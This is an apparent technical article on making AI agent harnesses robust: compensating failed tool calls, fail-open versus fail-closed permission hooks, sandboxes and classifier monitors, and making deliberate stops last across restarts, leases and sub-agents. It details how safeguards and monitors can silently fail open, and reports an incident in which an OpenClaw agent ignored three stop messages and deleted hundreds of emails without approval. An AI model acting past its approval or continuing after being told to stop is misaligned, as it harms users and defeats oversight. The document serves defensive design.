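When a harness can't hold an effect back, it may be able to compensate for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds compensation to existing agents by intercepting their tool calls. RAC writes each call to a persistent log as pending, then marks it as completed or failed. After a failure, it retries the call if the error looks temporary. If that doesn't work, it prompts a model for an alternative tool, and as a last resort it reverses the whole run.

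To reverse a run, RAC goes backwards through the log. For each completed call, it finds the compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes that tool's inputs from the original call and its result. It then runs the tool and marks the call as compensated. A developer can name these pairs in advance, or RAC can use a model to guess them.

If the reply to a payment call is lost, retrying the call or switching to an alternative tool, which might be a second payment service, could pay the customer twice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* notes that RAC has no idempotency mechanism.

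RAC also treats a tool without a known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, but argue that a tool that prints text has no inverse and that raising an error for every such tool would disrupt ordinary work. An email has no inverse either, so RAC could finish reversing the refund run without an error while the customer still has a message promising $80. A safer rule would let a developer mark printing as harmless and treat any other tool without an inverse as unresolved.

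Perera and colleagues tested reversal by asking an agent to book flights for three people, with the third booking set to fail. The agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and an ordinary LangGraph agent in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, both failed all three runs, a decline the researchers attribute to hallucinations. Three runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that logging the calls isn't enough if a model then guesses how to reverse them.

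*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans the whole trip and pairs each booking with a cancellation before it books anything. It saves the details a cancellation will need, including booking references, prices and cancellation deadlines. It also tracks which bookings depend on others, so after compensation it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

Chang and Geng's March 2025 experiments involved schedules but no real bookings. In one, friends were collecting each other for a wedding when an accident slowed traffic. DeepSeek R1's revised plan sent a driver to the airport, although under the original schedule he was by then driving back from it. SagaLLM avoids such mistakes by recording completed actions in a log that replanning can't change. A harness planning a reversal needs a similar log, because it can only compensate for what actually happened.

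Planning can also be wasteful when the plan keeps failing. Perera and colleagues tested a modified version of SagaLLM, because the published code didn't work for them, on a scheduling problem with permanently broken machines. Without a spending limit, it replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. In a simulation this wastes only tokens, but each real cancellation might carry a fee.

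### A crash in the middle of compensation

Compensating steps are external effects too, so they can also end up with unknown outcomes. Suppose a harness has booked two of the three flights, the third booking fails, and the harness dies while cancelling. A sufficient log might look like this:

1. Flight A: booked, reference A1.
2. Flight B: booked, reference B1.
3. Flight C: failed.
4. Decision: cancel the trip.
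5. Cancel B1: started.
6. Cancel B1: done.
7. Cancel A1: started, no result.

Because of entry 4, the new process continues cancelling, skips B1 and only has to deal with A1. Otherwise, it might treat the run as a half-finished trip and try flight C again.

Cancelling A1 must be safe to repeat. Cancelling a named booking usually is, because the airline can reply that it is already cancelled. Refunding a specific charge in full is similarly safe, but sending the customer $80 needs its own idempotency key, different from the original payment's. ARIES meets the same need in a database by logging each reversal and never undoing it.

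RAC's published procedure marks a call as compensated only after the compensation has run. If RAC stopped between those two steps, the log would still show the original call as completed, and a restarted rollback would compensate for it again. If RAC also recorded the start of each compensation, the log would show that the outcome was uncertain, as entry 7 does.

Compensating for a call whose outcome is unknown is a different mistake. If a harness charges a customer, loses the reply and refunds the charge to be safe, it gives away money whenever the charge never went through. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* calls this an orphaned compensation. The harness should first find out whether the charge went through, or use a refund operation that does nothing if there was no charge.

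Some compensations will still fail, for example because a deadline for free cancellation passed while the harness was down. Atomix then reports the effect as unresolved. In 600 trials with frequent compensation failures, its reports matched the true outcome every time. With this labelling switched off, it reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean even though they had left effects behind.

### A trip that goes over budget

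*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* gives an example in which nothing crashes and every call works. An agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. The total is €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900.

A saga can't repair this because the flight booking can't be undone. RAC would do worse if it found no cancellation tool for the flight, since it would then treat the booking as having no side effects. SagaLLM would probably avoid the loss by comparing the estimated total with the budget before booking, as long as prices didn't change between the check and the booking.

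Cordon and Atomix could hold both bookings back, but someone still has to supply the budget rule. Atomix leaves such checks to a function that a developer can attach to the commit. In a test of 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all 22 without such a function and none with it. The function also needs the prices, and a held request doesn't contain the final price if the airline reveals it only when confirming the booking.

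The agent therefore needs the services to offer quotes or expiring holds. A quote returns a price without booking anything, so the harness can add €900 and €700 and stop. If prices change quickly, an expiring hold is better because it reserves the seat or room for a while. The hold lapses unless the harness confirms it, which makes it fail-safe against unwanted bookings if the harness dies first.

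The harness can still crash after confirming only one of the bookings. If it confirms the flight first, the hotel hold may lapse and leave the traveller with a flight and nowhere to stay. The harness should confirm the refundable hotel first and the non-refundable flight last, so that a crash between the two leaves a hotel booking that a new process can cancel.

Harnesses can rarely discover automatically which tools offer quotes, holds or cancellations. Many tools are described through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface between agents and tools. Its standard annotations are four yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether repeating a call is safe. None describes a hold, a compensating tool or a way to check an unknown outcome. A July 2026 census in the same paper covered 98,291 tools. One publisher supplied 45 percent of them, and nearly half of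 the others had no hints. Perera and colleagues propose an extra annotation that names the compensating tool, which would help with cancellations but not with the non-refundable flight.

### Effects that other people have already seen

Even an exact inverse of an action can come after others have reacted to it. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, the supplier may already have ordered materials, and the withdrawal doesn't cancel that order. None of the systems that *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* compares, including RAC, Cordon and Atomix, can control such reactions.

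The same thing can happen inside a single task. Suppose an agent explores two plans in parallel. One plan reserves a meeting room, and the other sends invitations naming that room. If the harness then chooses the second plan and cancels the reservation made by the first, the guests have invitations to a room that is no longer reserved.

Atomix reduces this risk by holding the invitations back and tracking what each plan relies on, but the reservation is a reversible call, so outsiders can see it at once. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this so that Atomix can work with unmodified services. A harness can hold messages to people until everything the messages mention is final, though the refund customer then waits a few seconds for an email.

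### Steps that need a real result

The agent may need the payment service's response to decide what to do next, so holding back a payment can cause a problem that holding back an email usually doesn't. If the customer's card has expired, an agent that calls the service directly receives the rejection and can offer store credit. If the payment is held back, the agent receives only a "queued" acknowledgment, so it updates the order and writes an email about a payment that is about to fail.

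Atomix can optionally run a call immediately, like a reversible one, if the service has idempotency keys and a known outcome. The agent then gets a real answer, but the harness can no longer withhold the payment if a later step fails. RAC and SagaLLM carry the same risk on every call. Negotiation requires immediate calls because an agent can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer.

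Mohammadi and colleagues recommend keeping each transaction as small as the user's intention allows. The shop could make the payment its own transaction, after the approval and a check that the order is still unpaid. Once the result is in the journal, a second transaction could update the order and put the email in an outbox. If the harness stops between the two, its replacement finds the confirmed payment and runs the second transaction. Completing the remaining steps is much easier here than compensating, which would mean charging the customer $80.

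### Releasing several effects together

The harness has to release either the payment or the email first, and it may crash before it releases the other. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* argues that no runtime can remove this gap for irreversible effects on separate services unless the services take part in something like two-phase commit.

Mohammadi and colleagues state the same limit. If one release succeeds and the next keeps failing, Atomix stops after a fixed number of retries and records which effects went out and which didn't. An employee can work from this record, but only if the process lives long enough to write it. If the process crashes before then, its replacement has to use the log and the outside services to work out which effects went out.

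The order of release therefore matters. If the harness sends the email first and then stops, the customer is expecting money that nobody has sent. If it confirms the payment first, the worst result is that the customer has $80 and no explanation, and an outbox can still deliver the email when the harness restarts.

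## When a permission check or monitor fails

An agent can also keep running after the program that checks its actions has stopped. Suppose the shop checks each payment request against what the employee approved just before the payment is made. If the model's call to the payment service is for $800 instead of the approved $80, the check blocks it. If the check is down, the harness can fail open and send payments unchecked, or fail closed and block them all.

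*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless something explicitly permits it. This makes mistakes in the protection itself easier to detect. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which somebody soon notices, whereas a faulty mechanism for spotting forbidden requests tends to allow them, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

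Many checks on agents refuse bad actions but don't explicitly approve good ones. A program that only blocks bad payments does nothing to an acceptable $80 refund, whether the program is working or has crashed. The table shows how each kind of outage could affect the refund run.

| What is down | Failing open | Failing closed | Sign of trouble when failing open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check on payments | $800 can go out on an $80 approval | No refund goes out | An error notice, if anyone reads it |
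| The sandbox | A faulty script can reach files and servers outside its limits | The harness doesn't start | A warning at startup |
| The policy service | The agent works under old rules or none | The harness doesn't start | A warning at startup |
| The credential service | The harness pays with an old stored key | The harness can't pay | Possibly none |
| The journal | A refund goes out with no record of it | The refund waits | Possibly none until a crash |

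When any of these fails closed, refunds stop and someone complains.

### Permission hooks that crash or time out

A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. In Claude Code, a hook can block a call by exiting with code 2 or printing a deny decision. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference* as of November 2026, the call normally goes ahead if the hook crashes, can't start or times out. A crashing program usually exits with code 1, so a bug that crashes the shop's check would let through the payment it was meant to examine. Anthropic had already documented in July 2025 that only exit code 2 blocks a call.

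The default time limit for such a hook is 600 seconds. If the check hangs, the refund waits ten minutes and then proceeds to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules without having been checked. Depending on how the shop has set those rules, they may allow the refund, deny it or require a person's approval.

Since version 2.1.295, a developer can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on a hook that runs a command or contacts a web address. Hooks that call an MCP tool don't have this setting.

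Other harnesses and configurations behave differently:

| Harness | What goes wrong | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | A hook crashes, can't start or times out | The call goes ahead |
| Claude Code on Windows without Git Bash, November 2026 | A hook that runs through the shell fails or times out | Claude Code can block the call |
| Claude Agent SDK, November 2026 | A hook written as a function in the developer's program times out | The SDK blocks the call |
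| Codex, May 2026 | A hook returns an answer that Codex doesn't support | The call goes ahead |
| OpenClaw | The agent can't reach anyone for approval | OpenClaw denies the command |

Installing Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, can accidentally remove the Windows exception, so that a hook that used to block calls when it failed starts to let them through. Setting `onFailure` explicitly avoids this.

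The Codex row comes from OpenAI's *Hooks*. When a hook returns an answer that Codex doesn't support, Codex marks the hook as failed, reports the error and continues the tool call. One unsupported answer is "ask", which in Claude Code refers the decision to a person. If a shop's Claude Code hook answered "ask" for every refund above $50 and the shop moved it to Codex, those refunds could go ahead without anyone being asked. Vaughan (2026), who blogs about Codex, reports that exit codes other than 0 and 2 don't block the tool call in Codex either. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the hook system in version 0.133.

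Codex also skips a new or changed hook until someone has reviewed and trusted it, unless an administrator manages the hook centrally. This protects users from hostile hooks, but if a shop edits the hook that checks payments, even just to shorten its time limit, the agent runs without that check until someone reviews the change. Codex prints a warning at startup, but there may be no one to read it if the agent runs on a server overnight.

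Both products report at least some hook errors, so the warning in *Hook Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026) that a broken hook fails silently is a little too strong. For an unattended agent, though, the effect is nearly the same as silent failure unless the organisation running it collects those errors and alerts someone.

Failing closed can't prevent an action if the hook runs after it. *Module hooks* on docs.rs describes a Rust toolkit for Codex whose hooks fail open on a timeout by default, and it recommends failing closed for security hooks. But these hooks run after Codex has acted, so blocking only changes what the surrounding program receives.

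Blocking on failure is also wrong for some hooks. Claude Code can run a hook when the agent is about to finish, and blocking at that point sends the agent back to work. If a broken hook blocked every attempt to finish, the agent would keep working without being able to repair the hook. Claude Code therefore ignores `onFailure` for this type of hook.

### Sandboxes that cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the agent's shell commands can reach. It is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start because a required program is missing or the platform isn't supported, Claude Code runs the commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026. *Sandboxing*, a version of the same page from May, says Claude Code shows a warning when this happens. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes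 Claude Code exit at startup instead.

The "Strict sandbox mode" option prevents the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox, but it has no effect if the sandbox never started. Anyone who wants both protections has to set both options.

If a harness loses its sandbox, it may go back to asking the user to approve commands. In one mode, Claude Code skips the approval prompt for a command because the command runs inside the sandbox, so a command outside it should need approval. If the user has also turned off approval prompts, very little protection remains.

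A user can test the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file outside the permitted folders. Typing a file-creation command at Claude Code's prompt normally doesn't test the sandbox, because Claude Code runs the user's commands outside it. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so it would not restrict a refund agent that pays through an MCP tool.

### Policy and credential services that are unreachable

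A company can keep its rules for agents on a central server so that every machine blocks the same commands. Claude Code fetches these rules at startup and then every hour. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, as of September 2026, if the startup fetch failed, Claude Code used the rules from the last successful fetch, or no server rules if the machine had never fetched any. It warned the user in interactive sessions.

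This default is weakest just after a crash. If the refund agent's machine is lost and a replacement starts on a fresh one, the new machine has no saved copy of the policy server's rules. If the server is also down, perhaps because of the same outage, the agent starts without those rules. Rules installed on the machine itself would still apply.

Setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to `true` makes Claude Code exit if it can't fetch current rules. The server can deliver this setting, but a fresh machine hasn't received it yet, so an organization should also put it in the machine's own managed settings. Anthropic exempts the sign-in commands from the check because an expired login may have caused the fetch to fail, and the user would otherwise be unable to sign in again to fix it.

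A credential service issues the keys or tokens that the agent needs to use other services. If it fails, the system normally fails closed, because the payment service rejects requests without a valid credential. This protection is lost if the harness falls back on a permanent key in a configuration file. The refunds would then continue, and the shop might not discover that the agent was using a key nobody meant it to have.

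Jiang and colleagues use a similar arrangement for the whole agent. The model's program runs in a container with no network connection and no provider credentials, and a broker outside the container must authorise every call. If the broker crashes, the program has no other way to reach a paid service. This is closer to the railway air brake than a hook is, because losing the checking component itself prevents the action.

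### Monitors that return no verdict

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use this mode from 14 August 2026. A classifier outage therefore affects many users.

As of late November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, the response depends on what is missing:

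- If Anthropic's server reviews the session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action.
- If the server doesn't review the session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier.
- If auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the session starts in Manual mode, where a person has to approve most actions that change something.

Claude Code thus fails closed when the classifier returns no verdict and open when a hook crashes. This is probably because the ordinary permission rules still apply after a hook fails, whereas the classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve the action. Many hooks also do harmless jobs such as formatting code, and few users would want a broken formatter to stop all work.

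A monitor that only reads the agent's logs afterwards can't block an action such as a payment, so the agent carries on normally if the monitor stops. Operators need a separate signal that the monitor is still running, such as a regular heartbeat.

### Journals that cannot be written

A full disk or an unreachable database can prevent the harness from recording a refund. A harness that fails open sends the refund unrecorded and risks paying it again after a crash, while one that fails closed holds the refund until it has recorded the intended payment. Jiang and colleagues chose to fail closed because their guarantees depend on the record store responding.

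If the journal fails after the harness has sent the refund request, waiting can't help. The harness has recorded its intent but can't record the result. It should keep the confirmation in memory, keep trying to save it and start no further payments. If it crashes before the save succeeds, the refund's outcome is unknown.

Claude Code writes its transcript in the background, and Anthropic warns hook developers that the file may lag behind the conversation. A shop that uses Claude Code for refunds therefore needs to write to a separate journal before each refund.

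### The case for each default

Failing open means a minor fault doesn't keep customers waiting. Suppose the shop issues 100 refunds a day, and one request in 1,000 is for $800 instead of $80. With the check down, the expected loss is 100 × 0.001 × $720 = $72 a day. Handling 100 refunds by hand would probably cost more in wages.

But an outage may last much longer if the check fails open. Someone will probably investigate within hours if refunds stop, but if they continue as usual, the check might be down for three months before anyone notices an $800 refund in the accounts. The expected cost of those three months is about $6,500.

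The estimate also assumes that the check fails at random times. But a check with a time limit is more likely to fail when it is busy, for example during the returns rush after Christmas. Under a fail-open default, the shop would lose its protection just when the agent was handling the most money. An agent stuck in a loop could also make the check fail by sending more requests than it can handle.

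The best argument against failing closed is that people remove guards that get in their way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says some developers skip permission checks altogether, and presents auto mode as an alternative to frequent approval requests. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* describes how an overly strict sandbox breaks legitimate work in ways that look like unrelated bugs, and its fixes widen the sandbox's permissions. Both sources concern guards working as configured, so they are only indirect evidence about outages. Still, an employee with 100 angry customers and a broken payment check has a strong reason to switch the check off, and may forget to switch it back on.

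Failing closed can also cause harm in the middle of a run, because blocking every call is only safe before the first external effect. For example, if the check goes down after an agent pays a refund but before it closes the return, the order still shows an open return, which could lead to a second refund.

### Designs between open and closed

A harness can switch to read-only mode while a guard is down. The refund agent could still look up orders and prepare cases for approval, so employees have less to do once the check is working again. Claude Code's plan mode comes close to this. It lets the agent read files and explore but normally blocks edits to the project until the user approves a plan. The block doesn't apply in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, so a shop shouldn't assume from a mode's name that it is read-only.

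The harness can also reuse a recent permission for a short time. If the policy service confirmed at noon that the agent may issue refunds of up to $100, the harness might rely on that answer until 12:05. This lets the agent keep working while the service briefly restarts, but if a manager withdraws the permission at 12:01 and the service is down, the agent can keep issuing refunds until 12:05. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of remembered permissions for this reason. A saved answer also can't replace the check on individual payments, because each new payment still has to be examined.

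Saved restrictions are less risky than saved permissions. Claude Code applies saved rules immediately at startup, but since version 2.1.198 it has waited for the server to confirm some saved values, including credentials and proxy addresses, before using them. Otherwise, a bad proxy address could redirect the request meant to correct it.

For the refund agent, blocking only the tools whose effects are hard to reverse probably makes the most sense. A developer can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on the hook for payments and emails and let the order lookup continue. Steps that depend on a blocked call also have to wait.

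The rule should also account for what has already happened. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people out but not in. Similarly, a harness whose payment check is down could refuse to start new refunds while still updating orders whose refunds the payment service has already confirmed.

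## Deliberate stops and automatic restarts

The mechanisms that restart an agent after a crash and resume its work also do this after someone kills it deliberately, for example to stop a refund agent quickly when its payment check is broken. Suppose an employee learns that a customer never sent an item back, and kills the harness just after a colleague has approved the $80 refund. The service manager, a program that keeps servers running, detects the dead process and starts another. The new process reads the journal, finds an approved refund without a payment, and pays it. The refund goes out even though every part has worked as designed, because nothing in the journal distinguishes the kill from a crash.

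In *Can we disable KeepAlive temporarily for launchctl?*, a developer on Apple's forum describes the first half of this problem. The developer's script sent a program SIGTERM and waited for it to clean up and exit, but launchd, the macOS service manager, immediately restarted it. A durable execution engine can also move the work to another machine when the employee wants it stopped. In *Failures and error handling*, Temporal promises that an application will run to completion even if its workers crash.

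### Killing, cancelling and terminating a run

In Temporal, a workflow is the program that defines a run, an activity is a single step such as the payment, and a worker is a process that executes them. Killing a worker interrupts only the activities running on it. The workflow continues because it doesn't belong to a specific worker, according to an answer in *Temporal Queue Activities* on Temporal's forum. The server doesn't detect the crash itself, so it waits for the activity's time limit to pass and then normally schedules another attempt, according to Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures*. If the limit is one minute, killing the worker delays the refund by about a minute.

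An operator has to send the server a command to end the run. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two commands, both of which leave a record of who stopped the run and why.

| Action | What Temporal records | Does the workflow's clean-up code run? | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the worker | A timeout, once the limit has passed | No | Another worker continues it |
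| Cancel the workflow | A request to cancel | Yes | The workflow's code decides how to finish |
| Terminate the workflow | A termination | No | It closes at once, whatever step it had reached |

Temporal's *Interrupt a Workflow Execution* compares cancelling a workflow to SIGTERM and terminating it to killing a process. The second comparison is a little misleading, because terminating a workflow closes the run permanently, while the run stays open if a worker is killed.

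For a refund, cancelling the run is usually better than terminating it. If the payment has already gone through, the clean-up code can still update the order after a cancellation, whereas terminating would leave an open return that somebody might pay again. Temporal recommends terminating only runs that are stuck, and termination works even if no worker is available to respond.

Cancelling can be slow, though, because the request reaches an activity only when the activity sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still making progress. An activity that never sends one runs to its end. Workers also wait between passing heartbeats on, by default for 80 percent of the heartbeat timeout or 60 seconds, whichever is shorter. With a 30-second timeout, a cancellation could take about 24 seconds to arrive. In that time, an activity working through a list of returns and paying $80 every two seconds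 could pay another 12 customers, a total of $960.

Temporal also has a reset command, which terminates a run and starts a new one from an earlier point in its history, discarding all progress after that point. If an operator resets the refund run to a point before the payment, the new run's history won't include the payment, and the agent may pay again unless the service recognises the idempotency key.

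### Recording the stop

A harness without such an engine can make a stop last by storing it with the run:

1. The operator's tool writes the stop to durable storage, along with the run's number and the reason.
2. It then kills the process.
3. Any replacement reads the stop before doing anything else, and starts no new work on that run.
4. The replacement, or an employee, finds out what happened to any call whose outcome is unknown.

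If the tool killed the process first, the service manager might start a replacement before the stop was saved to disk. The stop, like a spent approval, also has to be stored separately from the checkpoints, or restoring an old checkpoint would erase it. In Earendil's example for Pi Durable, a new process opens the storage first and continues unfinished work only when the program calls `resume()`, which gives the developer a convenient place in between for the third step, checking for a stop.

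OpenClaw runs its agents in a background service called the Gateway. *Restart recovery* explains that if SIGKILL ends the Gateway, the next Gateway uses its database to find unfinished runs. It sends each eligible run a message asking the agent to "check the current state of anything that was in progress" and then continue. The page warns that effects may still happen more than once. OpenClaw also sends itself SIGKILL when its main thread has been stuck for five minutes, so that a service manager will restart it. OpenClaw therefore can't treat SIGKILL as a sign that the user wants the work to end.

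To make a deliberate stop last, the program supervising OpenClaw can give each Gateway a token. Work that started under one token doesn't resume under another, so the supervisor changes the token to prevent earlier work from resuming and keeps the same token to allow recovery.

Reboots can also undo a stop. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, a plain `gateway stop` on macOS unloads the service only until the next boot, so an agent stopped on Friday comes back if the computer restarts for an update on Saturday. Adding `--disable` keeps it off until somebody explicitly starts it. OpenClaw's two pages differ on whether work interrupted by an ordinary stop resumes at the next start, so a user who depends on either behaviour would need to test it.

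### An agent that ignored three stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, couldn't stop an OpenClaw agent that was clearing out her inbox. She had to run to her computer, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said the inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation, and her instruction was lost. Compaction replaces older text with a shorter version so that the conversation fits in the model's context.

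She then sent three messages from her phone: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that the agent carried on until she killed every process on the computer. When she asked about it afterwards, the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters pointed out to Yue that OpenClaw already recognised a plain "stop" as a command. Her longer messages presumably went to the model as ordinary conversation. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases and allowed punctuation after them, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might not have worked in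 that version either.

A longer list helps, but people don't choose their words carefully while an agent is deleting their email. A stop button that goes straight to the harness would be more reliable because nothing has to interpret it.

Killing the processes left no record that Yue wanted the work to end. If a user did the same under OpenClaw's current recovery rules, the service manager might restart the Gateway and the agent might receive a message to continue. The agent might stop because of the earlier protests in the transcript, but that would again depend on the model.

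### Three ways to stop a machine

The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop for industrial machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for robot arms. Each category has a rough equivalent for agents.

| Category | The machine | The agent | When it is the safest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | SIGKILL | Each further step does harm, and stopping halfway does less |
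| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | SIGTERM, a grace period, then SIGKILL | Stopping halfway does harm, and the harness still responds properly |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | Pause | The harness is working properly, and the work should continue later |

Yue needed a category 0 stop because each deleted email made things worse, so stopping partway was better than finishing. A database migration needs category 1, with a grace period long enough to finish or undo the current batch. Category 2 suits a refund run that has to wait while the payment service is down. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* describes a command that stops a run from making new progress without losing its state.

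wenglor's *Stop Category* allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2. The same rule makes sense for agents. A paused harness still has its credentials, and a bug or a careless click could set it going again, so a pause is a poor response to an agent that an attacker may control.

A machine can still be dangerous after its power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay clear while it coasts to a halt. Similarly, a payment request that has already been sent, or a script that outlives the harness, can still take effect after the harness is killed. SIGKILL also removes only the process, which a service manager can replace. Revoking the agent's payment credential is arguably closer to cutting the power, because it also stops the replacement and any stray scripts from making payments, although it can't recall a payment that the service has accepted.

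Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* adds two rules that carry over well to agents. A stop must take priority over a start, and a service manager breaks this rule when it restarts an agent that someone stopped on purpose. Resetting a stop must also not create a hazard, which it could do in software. Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows* describes a system for running background tasks that queues new runs during a pause and starts them when the pause ends. If 200 returns arrived over a weekend, unpausing on Monday could release $16,000 of refunds before anyone had checked that the original fault was gone.

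### Heartbeats, leases and fencing tokens

After a kill or a loss of contact, someone has to decide when a replacement may start. Missing heartbeats aren't enough to decide this, because heartbeats stop arriving whether the worker has crashed, frozen or lost its network connection. A lease gives the old worker a time by which it must stop.

Suppose a worker needs a lease to handle a return, and each lease lasts 30 seconds:

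1. The lease server gives worker A the lease and a fencing token, the number 7, which is higher than any it has issued before for this return.
2. A renews the lease every 10 seconds. It counts the 30 seconds from when it sent each renewal request, so it won't overestimate the time left if the reply is slow.
3. If A can't renew, it stops starting external effects a few seconds before the lease expires, to leave time for any request already on its way.
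4. Once the lease has expired, the server can give worker B a new lease and the token 8.

For a worker that is running but has lost contact, this works like a dead man's switch. A frozen worker can't carry out the third step because it can't detect that time is passing. Kleppmann (2016) notes that programs have sometimes paused for several minutes while reclaiming memory, and that the database HBase once had this bug. Checking the lease just before each write doesn't fix this, since the worker can freeze between the check and the write. The developers of etcd, a data store that offers such locks, also warn that leases depend on the clocks of both the lock service and its clients, so the shared resource has to check tokens itself.

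Most payment services don't check fencing tokens, so suppose the shop puts its own gateway in front of one. The gateway stores the highest token it has received for each return and rejects any request for that return with a lower token.

| Time | What happens | Highest token at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A gets a lease and token 7, and sends the token to the gateway | 7 |
| 10:00:20 | A renews for the second time, which extends the lease to 10:00:50 | 7 |
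| 10:00:24 | A confirms that its lease is valid, records that it is about to refund $80, and freezes before sending the request | 7 |
| 10:00:40 | An employee cancels the refund | 7 |
| 10:00:50 | A's lease expires | 7 |
| 10:00:55 | B gets a lease and token 8, and sends the token to the gateway | 8 |
| 10:00:56 | B finds no payment, reads the cancellation and closes the run | 8 |
| 10:03:10 | A wakes and sends the refund with token 7, and the gateway rejects it | 8 |

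A's lease had 26 seconds left when A checked it, so the check was correct but didn't help. An idempotency key wouldn't have helped either, because no earlier request had used it. The payment service would have treated A's request as new and sent the $80.

The protection starts only when the gateway receives the higher token. Hazelcast, whose software provides locks with fencing tokens, also describes the second client passing on its token before the first one wakes. If A had woken at 10:00:52, the gateway would have accepted token 7 and paid a refund that the employee had already cancelled. Sending the gateway a higher token as part of the cancellation would be safer, because it would have blocked A from 10:00:40.

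Tokens also help resolve unknown outcomes. Once the gateway has received token 8, it can't accept a late request from A. If the record then shows no payment, A's payment hasn't happened and won't, unless the gateway had already forwarded the request to the payment service. The shop still needs an idempotency key for that case.

### Workers that accept a job and die

A manager that gives jobs to remote workers needs similar rules. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) describes a manager that asks three workers for estimates on extracting text from a PDF, then gives the job to the worker with the lowest estimate. If SIGKILL ends that worker after it has accepted the job, the manager receives no further messages about it, not even an error.

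The manager therefore sets a deadline of twice the worker's estimate plus 30 seconds. A two-second job gets 34 seconds, and a ten-minute job gets 20 and a half minutes. The deadline is stored in a database, so it survives if the manager restarts. Once a second, the manager checks for overdue jobs and offers them to workers again.

Restarting the manager caused a different error. The manager checked deadlines before reading the results that had arrived while it was down, so finished jobs looked overdue and ran again. A five-second delay before the first check made this less likely, but a finished job can still run again if its result takes longer than that to arrive.

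Each assignment also has an attempt number. The manager accepts a result only if it comes from the current worker and carries the current number, so a slow worker can't overwrite its replacement's result. This is enough for extracting text, but if the job were a refund, both workers might have paid the customer before the manager rejected the late result.

Temporal has the same limit. When an activity times out, its code keeps running on the old worker, possibly at the same time as the next attempt. Temporal discards the late result, so the history could show one refund while the customer has received $160. Several of its toolkits make the worker cancel the activity about five seconds after the time limit, but by then a payment that takes two seconds has already gone out.

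*Heartbeats & Recovery*, the documentation for a small task queue, treats a job that a worker has claimed but not started as safe to reassign. As with a claimed refund call, the original worker may still resume and start the job, so it should have to confirm its claim first.

### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. Suppose the returns agent assigns each refund to a sub-agent on another server. If someone stops only the returns agent, the sub-agents can keep issuing refunds.

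Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* sets what happens to a child run when its parent closes. Temporal can terminate the child (the default), ask it to cancel, or leave it running. For refunds, asking the child to cancel is probably best, since a child terminated just after a payment can't update the order. Killing the parent's worker doesn't close the parent run, so the policy doesn't take effect.

In OpenClaw, whether sub-agents stop depends on how their parent run ends. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* says that an explicit stop of a parent run also cancels its sub-agents and their own sub-agents. If the parent finishes or times out, the sub-agents keep running. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running even after an explicit stop. If OpenClaw can't cancel everything, it reports an error, and its `/stop` command reports how many sub-agents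 stopped and how many didn't. This is more useful than a general "stopped" because the user knows to look for sub-agents that are still running.

Cloudflare's toolkit has a command that stops a sub-agent and everything below it at once. But Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* explains that the sub-agent keeps its storage and starts again the next time something calls it. A parent that retries failed calls could therefore restart a sub-agent seconds after an operator stopped it.

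A stop command can't reach a sub-agent whose server has lost its connection to the parent. A lease that only the parent can renew covers this case, because the sub-agent stops when it no longer receives renewals. But a crash of the parent then also stops all its sub-agents, even those doing useful work. That is reasonable for sub-agents that handle refunds, but less so for ten research agents halfway through a long search.

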